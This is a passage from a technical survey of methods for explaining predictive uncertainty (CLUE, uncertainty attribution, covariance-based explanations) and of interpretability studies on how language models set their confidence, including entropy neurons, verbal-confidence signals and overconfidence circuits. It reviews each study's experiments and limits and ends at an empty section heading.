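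Antorán and colleagues then ran a user study to test whether the explanations help people anticipate uncertainty. Ten machine learning graduate students took each of four versions of a survey. Each version had 18 questions, nine about law-school performance and nine about criminal reoffending. Each question showed one case that the model was uncertain about and one that it was certain about, and participants had to predict whether the model would be certain about a third case. The versions differed only in where the certain case came from.

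| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Real case that a person judged similar | 62.2% |
| Random real case | 61.7% |
| One step along the slope | 52.8% |

Each percentage is based on 180 answers. CLUE's lead over each alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the test assumes that the answers are independent, and Antorán and colleagues note that they may not be. Explanations based on the slope did worse than random examples.

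This is direct evidence that explaining uncertainty can help people anticipate it in new cases. But the participants predicted when the model would be uncertain, not when it would be wrong. No group saw an explanation of the prediction itself, so the study can't show whether explaining uncertainty works better than explaining predictions.

### Tracing entropy back to pixels

CLUE produces a changed input, but the size of a change in a pixel doesn't show how much that pixel contributed to the uncertainty. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, calculate such contributions with a path method. The basic version, *integrated gradients*, turns a reference image x⁰ gradually into the actual image x and adds up the effect of each pixel on the entropy along the way:

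$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H\bigl(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference in entropy between the two images. In one photo from a dataset of dogs and cats, the highest scores fell on a leash and a human hand.

The usual reference is a black image. Black pixels in the input then always score 0 because they don't change, and the images in between don't resemble the training data. Perez and colleagues instead use a realistic image with the same predicted class and almost no predictive entropy, which they find with a search similar to CLUE's. They also make the path pass through the autoencoder's codes so the images in between stay realistic.

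To test the scores, they blurred the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded how much of the entropy disappeared. The table shows the average reduction in entropy after blurring removed up to 1% of the information in images of digits, or up to 5% in photos of faces. The face classifiers had to detect a smile or bags under the eyes.

| Method | Digits | Smiles | Bags under the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
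| Integrated gradients, plain reference | 46.9% | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| Same, realistic reference | 75.1% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Realistic reference and path | 74.7% | 31.8% | 17.3% |
| CLUE | 26.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The realistic reference accounts for all of the improvement on digits, but the realistic path matters for faces, especially smiles. These are the methods' best results, because Perez and colleagues chose the amount of blur for each task and stronger blurring lowered every method's score.

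CLUE did best in its own user study but poorly here, probably because the tests measure different things. If a digit is ambiguous because a stroke is missing, CLUE highlights the empty space where the stroke should be. That would help a person, but blurring empty space removes almost no entropy.

CLUE, its later variants and the path method need a new search for every input. In *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) consider such searches too slow for real-time use. Their method, UA-Backprop, works backwards through an ensemble in a single pass and needs no autoencoder.

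The method first divides the uncertainty among the classes. If an image classifier gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their terms in the entropy formula are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46 bits. It then passes these amounts back to the *logits*, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, with most of each class's amount going to its own logit. Finally, it spreads each logit's share over the pixels that influence that logit, and averages the results over the ensemble.

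UA-Backprop rescales the pixel scores at each stage, so they add up to the total uncertainty. The scores are also positive by design, which means that, unlike the path method, UA-Backprop can't show that part of an image makes the model more certain.

Wang and colleagues also use the scores to retrain the model, giving extra weight to regions with middling scores and less to both the empty background and the most problematic areas. They report better accuracy and robustness. This shows that the scores are useful for training, but not that they identify the causes of uncertainty, since other ways of directing the network's attention might help as much.

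### Comparing explanations across an ensemble

If uncertainty comes from disagreement between the members of an ensemble, an explanation can show which features they disagree about. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain each member's prediction separately and then calculate how the explanations vary:

$$R_{ij} = \operatorname{Cov}_m\bigl(e_i^{(m)},\, e_j^{(m)}\bigr)$$

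Here e_i^(m) is the contribution of feature i to the prediction of member m. The result is a table with a row and a column for every feature. Its diagonal contains the variance of each feature's contribution, and the other entries are interactions between pairs of features. If each member's contributions add up to its prediction, the table's entries add up to the variance of the ensemble.

Suppose three members forecast demand from price and weather.

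| Member | Contribution of price | Contribution of weather | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 56 | 103 |
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 97 |
| 3 | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Price contributions differ from their average by −3, 0 and 3, so their variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. Weather contributions differ from theirs by 6, −3 and −3, so their variance is (36 + 9 + 9)/3 = 18. The covariance is (−3 × 6 + 0 × −3 + 3 × −3)/3 = −9, and it appears twice in the table, once for each order of the pair. The total is 6 + 18 − 9 − 9 = 6, which matches the variance of the forecasts 103, 97 and 100.

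A point attribution gives price and weather 50 each, but the covariance table shows that the members' attributions vary far more for weather than for price. The variations partly cancel, because the member that relies most on weather relies least on price.

Bley and colleagues reduce the table to one score per feature in two ways. The first keeps only the diagonal, which gives 6 for price and 18 for weather. The second also splits each interaction equally between its two features, which gives 6 − 9 = −3 for price and 18 − 9 = 9 for weather. So price adds to the uncertainty by the first method but reduces it by the second.

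Neither version predicts how the variance changes if one feature stops contributing. Without weather, the forecasts vary only through price, and the variance stays at 6. Without price, the variance rises to 18, because price no longer offsets the disagreement about weather. A developer who removed price because of its positive diagonal score would therefore triple the variance.

The method works with any technique for explaining single predictions. Bley and colleagues mainly use *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes credit for the output back through the network layer by layer, and call the combination CovLRP. Another version, CovGI, uses gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature.

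### Whether second-order explanations are better

Ordinary attribution methods can also explain uncertainty if the analyst treats the ensemble's variance as the output. Bley and colleagues compared this simpler approach with theirs on seven datasets, including house prices, wine quality and electricity prices. They used ensembles of ten networks and ten variants of one network made by switching off random neurons (*dropout*).

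Their test, *feature flipping*, removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and replaces each with values that are plausible given the remaining features. If the scores are right, the variance should fall quickly. The table shows the area under the resulting variance curve, averaged over the 100 most uncertain test cases in each dataset. A smaller area is better.

| Method | Ensemble | Dropout |
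|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, interactions shared | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal only | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, interactions shared | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient × input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

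CovLRP with the diagonal only was best or joint best in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and uncertainty method. It was far better than sensitivity analysis, but its average score (lower is better) was only 7% below that of ordinary LRP for ensembles and 11% below for dropout.

Most of the gain comes from discarding the interactions. When they are kept, the covariance scores are close to those of the corresponding ordinary method. For gradient × input, there is a mathematical reason. If every member is a weighted sum of the features, applying gradient × input to the variance gives exactly twice the shared covariance scores (−6 and 18 in the demand example), so the two methods rank the features identically. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions hold only near the original input, so they become unreliable as the test removes more features.

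Interactions can still be informative to a person. In February 2020, a storm caused very high wind-power production in Germany, and an ensemble that predicted electricity prices became highly uncertain. CovLRP showed strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues therefore suspected that the difference between demand and renewable production drives the uncertainty. Over the whole month, uncertainty was indeed higher when that difference was smaller.

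They also tested whether CovLRP can identify a gap in the training data. They trained five image networks to classify celebrity photos as male or female, after removing every photo with eyeglasses, and repeated the experiment with hats. Then they trained the networks further on the removed photos. Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. In the 100 test photos where uncertainty fell most, CovLRP had attributed much of the original uncertainty to the eyeglasses or hat, and this share dropped after the extra training.

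The experiment confirms that CovLRP can detect a known gap. But the researchers chose the extra photos before seeing any explanations, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that explanations lead to better choices of data. Testing that would require comparing photos chosen with CovLRP against the same number chosen at random or by total uncertainty alone.

### Explaining a separate variance output

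Covariance methods explain disagreement between models in an ensemble, but not noise that every model predicts equally. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues explain this noise by adding a second output to an ordinary network to predict the variance, then applying a standard attribution method to that output.

The network first learns to predict the mean μ, and then trains further to minimize

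$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This loss is smallest when the predicted variance σ² equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to predict a large variance for the kinds of input where its errors tend to be large. Developers can add the variance output to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

Iversen and colleagues built artificial datasets in which known features control the noise, and a version of a handwritten digit dataset with known sources of uncertainty. They measured what share of those features a method recovers and what share of its total score falls on them. They also added random noise to the three features with the highest scores. If those features matter, the predicted variance should then track the size of the model's errors less closely.

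The simple approach did better in most settings than CLUE and a Shapley method based on the work of Watson and colleagues. This suggests that an auxiliary generative model isn't necessary when the uncertainty comes from noise in the data. It's still unclear which method is better for epistemic uncertainty, because a variance output is fitted to errors in the training data and may be badly wrong about inputs unlike that data.

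### Whether the tests themselves are reliable

The studies so far used different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Schiller and colleagues applied eight metrics to versions of the covariance method that use only the diagonal. They tested five attribution techniques on wine-quality data and four on handwritten digits, with 100 random test cases in each of five rounds.

Two of the techniques for the wine data, LIME and a sampled version of SHAP, estimate their scores from random changes to the input. Two runs on the same network therefore give different scores, and the covariance method would count this difference as disagreement between ensemble members. Schiller and colleagues deliberately included both techniques, expecting them to do poorly on good metrics. The table shows four of the metrics for the wine data with dropout.

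| Metric | LRP | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking when repeated (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Shift detection (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Change after small input changes (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |

Shift detection sets one feature to four standard deviations above its average and checks whether it rises in the method's ranking. A feature that rises from tenth place to second scores 0.8, and a negative score means it fell. LRP and integrated gradients passed this test on the wine data, while SHAP and LIME failed.

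SHAP's rankings had almost no correlation from one run to the next, but its feature-flipping score was only 9% worse than LRP's. Small differences in these scores, such as CovLRP's 7% lead over ordinary LRP, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Schiller and colleagues point out that removing a feature may create an unusual input and so add uncertainty. SHAP even had the best result for small input changes, despite its nearly random rankings.

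The results for digits were different again. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of random patches, which should have made those patches a source of uncertainty. The patches' rank instead fell on average for every technique, with scores between −0.14 and −0.44. Either all the attributions were wrong or the test doesn't work for images, and the experiment can't show which.

For most metrics, the attribution techniques also differed in which inputs they did well on. The correlation was below 0.5 in 12 of 16 comparisons. For feature flipping, the correlation was 0.82 on wine and 0.04 on digits.

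Schiller and colleagues also compared two metrics that are both meant to measure how well uncertainty carries through to the attributions. One is shift detection, and the other checks the scores against a mathematical approximation of dropout. On the wine data, the correlations between the two metrics ranged from −0.11 to 0.09. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of quality. Another possible explanation is that at least one of them doesn't measure what it should.

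### A medical application

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The prediction's uncertainty score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist said that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked.

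Their method, egRUE, doesn't measure entropy or disagreement within an ensemble. It trains an extra network to reconstruct the patient's data from the prediction model's internal summary of them. Poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The uncertainty score is

$$\sigma = \sum_j \omega_j\,\lvert x_j - \hat x_j\rvert$$

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value of feature j and ωⱼ is that feature's share of the importance in an ordinary point attribution. Each term of the sum is the feature's contribution to the uncertainty. The method thus uses an explanation of the prediction to build an explanation of the uncertainty.

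On two cancer datasets and two sets of medical images, a randomly chosen wrong prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one between 79% and 93% of the time. For colorectal cancer, plain entropy did equally well, at 81%. The scores can therefore help detect errors, but their advantage over simpler measures varies.

The researchers tested egRUE's explanations by removing the features it scored as most uncertain and retraining the model. On the colorectal data, performance stayed higher and steadier than when they removed features by reconstruction error alone. They take this as a sign that egRUE finds the uncertain features, but a ranking that put useless features first would also pass this test.

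They also asked five medical experts to judge nine predictions about images of blood cells. Three were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw each prediction and its uncertainty score, and then the explanation.

When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and in four of 15 responses the explanation made an expert more confident in the prediction. In all four, the expert said that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty.

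The study is small and has no control group, but confident errors matter most for rare failures. Uncertainty scores don't flag them, and a sensible-looking explanation may make people trust them more.

### From known noise to rare harms

These experiments support only the conclusion that several methods can find a source of uncertainty when it affects many outputs and researchers know what it is. The models tested predicted numbers or class labels. In a chat model, the harm that worries a developer may be rare, unknown in advance and spread over countless possible texts.

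Small ensembles are one obstacle, because no method can trace a failure to inputs if the failure doesn't appear in the sample. If one in a thousand random variants of a network produces an extreme output, a sample of ten variants has a 99% chance of missing it.

Entropy has a different problem. Removing a word from the prompt could make the wording of a chat model's refusals more or less varied, which would change the entropy a great deal without affecting the chance of a harmful answer.

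Applying feature flipping to the harmful answers themselves would require a very large number of samples. Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 harmful answers, or about 100 million samples. Removing 50 words one at a time and measuring the probability after each removal would take about 5 billion samples for a single prompt, and more if the removals make the harmful answer even rarer.

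## Interventions on the parts of language models that set confidence

To learn how a model turns an input into uncertainty, researchers change parts inside the model while it runs and measure how its confidence changes. Tests on inputs can show that a word or a pixel makes the model uncertain, but not how this happens inside the model.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes that information. The attention heads and the MLP each add their output to the state. After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the state, and a final matrix converts it into one logit for each token in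 the vocabulary.

Researchers mainly use three interventions. *Ablation* removes what a part contributes, usually by replacing its output with its average output over many texts. *Activation patching* copies an internal state, or the output of one part, from one run of the model into another. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to an internal state, such as the average difference between the states in high-confidence and low-confidence runs.

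These methods change one thing and leave the rest of the model alone, so they can show that a part affects confidence. Correlation is not enough to show this, because a part may carry information that the model never uses. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found examples of such unused information in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's state whether an answer was right. The probes worked even at some tokens where steering had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

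### Neurons that widen the next-token distribution

A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If every logit shrinks by the same factor, the probabilities move closer together but keep their order. The table shows this for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
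| A | 6 | 95.0% | 3 | 78.6% |
| B | 3 | 4.7% | 1.5 | 17.5% |
| C | 0 | 0.24% | 0 | 3.9% |

Halving the logits triples the entropy, from 0.30 to 0.90 bits. A is still the most likely token, but C is about 17 times as likely as before.

A few neurons in the last layer of many language models, known as *entropy neurons*, affect the model's confidence. Researchers first noticed them in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, because they have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work.

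The internal state of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the final matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds 5.2 at right angles to it. The total length rises to √(3² + 5.2²), or about 6. Normalization divides the state by a number proportional to its length, so the part that affects the logits, and therefore every logit, is half as large as it would be without the neuron.

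To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons once normally and once with the normalization factor held fixed. The two ablations had about the same effect for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, fixing the factor removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. A point attribution that counts only each neuron's direct contribution to the logits would therefore miss the entropy neurons.

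Widening the distribution can lower the *loss*, which language models are trained to minimize. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example above, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.24 if A comes next, but lowers it from 6.05 to 3.24 if C does. If only A and C could come next, the wider distribution would have a lower average loss whenever C came next more than about 6% of the time.

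Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neuron 2378 of GPT-2 Small's last layer. On web text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model's prediction was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model strongly but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow the token "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

They also studied the neuron on repeated text, which a model can usually continue by copying. They used 100 passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, and found that the model's entropy and loss were much lower in the second copy than in the first. When they stopped neuron 2378 from rising above its average level in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to another 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain that the repetition would continue. Disabling the three attention heads most involved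 in copying brought the neuron's activity close to its level in the first copy, which shows that the heads that detect repetition also activate this neuron.

The same work reported the discovery of *token-frequency neurons*, which change the logits directly. They move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text, which is a sensible default when the model has little other information. In Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data, predictions with higher entropy were closer to those frequencies. One neuron in this model lowers confidence by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This moves the prediction towards the true frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than they occur.

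### Later tests of entropy neurons

Later work found entropy neurons in models with up to 8 billion parameters but revised the account of what they do. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements to repeat, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, normally continued this with "English", but it answered "Japanese" after the researchers ablated 12 entropy neurons.

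Such switches were rare. When Phi-1.5 had originally given neither its learned answer nor the one in the prompt, ablating the entropy neurons switched it to the prompt's answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. When it had given its learned answer, it switched only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The largest shift was 6.2%, in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Entropy neurons changed more answers than about 99% of random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 91% to 92.5% of them in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. The models always wrote their top-ranked token in this test, so each switch means that the ranking changed. The neurons therefore have a small effect on which answer a model gives, as well as on its confidence.

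In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights don't reliably identify them. This complicates a result about *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant and often changes its confidence. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared entropy neurons before and after this stage in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found largely the same neurons with similar weights, and concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But they chose the neurons from the quarter with the largest output weights, which may have excluded the true entropy neurons in the Llama 3 family. They also didn't intervene on the neurons, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still have a different effect if post-training changes how strongly it activates.

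Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by retraining GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scaling factor instead of normalization. In the retrained GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, which supports the explanation that these neurons act through normalization. The model also became more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think this increase is too large to come only from disabling the entropy neurons.

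GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, also developed rare but extreme failures. On The Pile, a broad collection of texts, its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, but its average loss rose from 2.44 to 130.22. Since 99.9% of its losses remained below about 49, the remaining 0.1% must average more than 100,000. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8.

These failures came from a few sequences and disappeared when the researchers removed texts containing tokens, such as control characters, that never occur in the retraining data. On the remaining texts, the average loss was within 0.03 of the original model's, so a test on ordinary text would have made the edit look almost harmless.

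### When a model computes the confidence it states

Entropy neurons affect the next-token distribution, which users of a chat model rarely see. Users can, however, ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which is called its *verbal confidence*. Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether a model computes verbal confidence only when asked for it or already while answering.

Their prompts contained a trivia question, Gemma's short answer, a line break, a request to rate its confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A token's state can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the line break can't reflect the request. If that state contains a confidence signal that determines the rating, the model computed the signal before processing the request. The table shows the results of intervening at three tokens.

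| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Next token | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Moved the rating, mostly in layers 21–25 | No effect | Moved the rating, mostly in layers 30–35 |
| Restoring the original state after corrupting the answer | Partly restored the rating, most at layer 25 | No effect | Almost fully restored it, after layer 30 |
| Replacing the state with an average | Partly disrupted the rating, most at layer 25 | No effect | Partly disrupted it, after layer 30 |
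| Inserting the state from another question | Moved the rating towards that question's, most at layer 26 | No effect | Same result, in later layers |

Each intervention took effect in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon, as expected if the model stores the signal first and retrieves it later. In the last row, inserting the state from a high-confidence answer to a different question raised the rating, and inserting one from a low-confidence answer lowered it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence caused much less change. If the line break contained only a copy of the answer, which the model evaluated after the request, these swaps should have disrupted the rating without moving it in any particular direction.

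Kumaran and colleagues then traced the signal by blocking attention between some tokens. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | About 10% |
| From the token after the line break to the final colon (control) | About 10% |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% |
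| From the line break to the final colon | About 21% |

The model doesn't seem to evaluate the question and answer afresh at the final colon, since blocking the colon's access to them had no more effect than the control. But even the strongest block left nearly four-fifths of the ratings unchanged, so the signal must have other routes. With the original prompt, blocking the connection from the line break to the colon had no effect, and Kumaran and colleagues suspect the signal passed through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

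The stored signal also contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Steering just before the answer began had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe verbal confidence as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

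Additional information shapes the model's stated confidence, but did not make it better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher average token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time, and a higher stated confidence 71% of the time.

The main pattern recurred in mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In Magistral Small, however, replacing the state at the line break with an average no longer disrupted the rating, apparently because the written reasoning provided other routes to it.

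### Circuits behind overstated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of language models that make verbal confidence too high. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about 3 billion parameters each, on short factual questions from PopQA and NQOpen and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The models answered each question, then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

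For each wrong answer the model gave, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the right answer in its place. They measured confidence as the average logit of six high ratings, from 70 to 99, minus the average logit of six low ones, from 0 to 30. They kept the cases where substituting the right answer sharply reduced this measure, so the model was confident in its own wrong answer and much less confident in the right one.

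They then estimated how much each connection between the model's parts contributed to the difference. Patching more than 500,000 connections one at a time would be slow, so they used a version of integrated gradients, the technique that Perez and colleagues applied to pixels. The 3,000 highest-scoring connections form the *circuit*. The circuit alone reproduced at least 70% of the confidence gap, and removing it from the full model eliminated 74% to 79% of it.

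The circuits consist mainly of MLP blocks in the middle and later layers, with a few attention heads. Of the ten highest-ranked parts, eight were the same across all three datasets in Qwen, and seven in Llama. Some early MLP blocks in Llama ranked highly, but ablating them one at a time had no effect on confidence, so they probably just pass the signal along. Rewording the question about confidence changed the circuit somewhat, leaving six to eight of Qwen's top ten parts on PopQA the same.

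To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues either ablated the top ten parts while the model produced its rating or steered them away from the direction associated with overconfidence. The table shows the expected calibration error on all questions, including those the model answered correctly.

| Model and dataset | Original | Ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
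| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Steering also reduced the error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best steering strength using the same questions. Ablation was much less reliable and had almost no benefit on MMLU.

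The large reductions are good evidence that these parts affect stated confidence, but there are easier ways to correct it. Zhao and colleagues compared steering with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. Platt scaling had a lower error than the best steering in all four settings they compared. Platt scaling requires a set of questions with known answers but no access to the model's internals.

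### Attention heads and confident wrong answers

CoCHI (Class-oriented Causal Head Intervention), which Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, intervenes while the model answers, whereas adjusting a rating leaves the answer unchanged. The method uses multiple-choice questions and defines confidence as the highest probability the model assigns to any option.

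The method sorts a small sample of answers, typically fewer than 50, into four classes.

| | Confidence of at least 50% | Confidence below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Confident and right | Unsure but right |
| Wrong | Confident and wrong | Unsure and wrong |

For each class, CoCHI then learns a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for the output of every attention head. It tunes these factors to keep the model giving the same answers, whether right or wrong. It does this twice, once with a preference for turning heads off and once with a preference for leaving them on. A head is *facilitating* for the class if its factor is at least 0.5 both times.

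CoCHI lists the heads that promote confident errors, plus those that don't promote confident right answers. It then switches off the six to eight highest-scoring of these heads for every question. The table compares the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with those for temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by the same number. Temperature scaling can't change which option ranks first, so it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged.

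| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CoCHI | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.1% | 61.2% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5% | 57.7% | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| OpenBookQA | 68.3% | 67.0% | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 73.6% | 73.1% | 0.120 | 0.096 |

The improvement in calibration is consistent but modest. On these four datasets, CoCHI's calibration error was 0.006 to 0.025 lower than temperature scaling's for both Llama and Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy hardly changed, and the gain of 1.1 percentage points on MMLU is well within the reported spread of ±6.3 points.

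One control experiment casts doubt on whether CoCHI finds the heads responsible for confident errors. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that facilitate those errors, without limiting the number to the top few, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The heads therefore seem necessary for answering questions in general, including those the model gets right. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered accuracy about as much, to 21.1%, so the number of heads switched off may have mattered more than their role.

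CoCHI also helped less with confident errors, its main target, than with correct answers given with low confidence. If the researchers formed these groups from the original model's answers, some improvement would be likely even without well-chosen heads. Both groups have extreme confidence by definition, so any disturbance to the model tends to move their confidence back towards the middle.

### Self-evaluation or a fixed bias

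Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence reflects sophisticated self-evaluation, whereas Zhao and colleagues find that the circuit behind overconfidence is largely insensitive to whether the answer is right. These conclusions seem to conflict partly because "confidence" is used for different quantities.

| Work | What it measures | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Entropy of the next token | GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA2 7B |
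| Kumaran and colleagues | Stated confidence in an earlier answer | Gemma 3 27B |
| Zhao and colleagues | Preference for high over low ratings, mainly for selected wrong answers | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Ren and colleagues | Probability of the chosen answer option | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B |

Only two of these works study verbal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues explain why one answer gets a higher rating than another, while Zhao and colleagues explain why ratings of wrong answers are too high. Both accounts can be true. Suppose three answers have a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of being right, and a model rates them 70%, 80% and 90%. The ratings rank the answers correctly but are too high by 40 percentage points on average. Subtracting 40 points from each would reduce the average gap to about 7 points without adding any information about which answers are right.

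The calibration results suggest that steering mostly lowers every rating by about the same amount. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, a uniform shift like this reduces its Brier score by a² − b², where a and b are the average overconfidence before and after. For Llama on MMLU, the calibration errors of 0.171 before steering and 0.074 after imply a reduction of 0.024, close to the actual 0.023. The formula also comes close for Llama on the other two datasets. For Qwen on PopQA, it accounts for only about three-quarters of the reduction, so steering must have done more than lower the average rating.

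The main evidence that the circuit ignores correctness comes from replacing the model's wrong answer with alternatives. In one example, the model answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows the average change in the gap between high and low ratings for Qwen on PopQA.

| Replacement | Example | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Politician | −8.50 |
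| Right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | Board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by a similar amount whether the replacement answer was right, wrong or absurd. The circuit therefore tracks whether an answer is the model's own, not whether it is correct. A check against a model's own beliefs would work the same way if those beliefs were wrong, so the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues describe may be detailed and still accept a misconception.

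The selection of cases also limits the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit only in cases where the right answer lowered the model's confidence, so they were unlikely to find a part that reliably detects right answers. When they repeated the search on cases where the right answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, which shared none of its top ten parts with the first. Verbal confidence as a whole may therefore be more sensitive to correctness than the overconfidence circuit.

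The two teams also intervened at different points. Zhao and colleagues changed the model only at the last token before the rating, while Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation stored much earlier, just after the answer. A model could store a useful evaluation there and then add an upward bias when it produces the rating. To test this, researchers would need to look for both the stored evaluation and the overconfidence circuit in the same model.

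### Effects on answers and rare outputs

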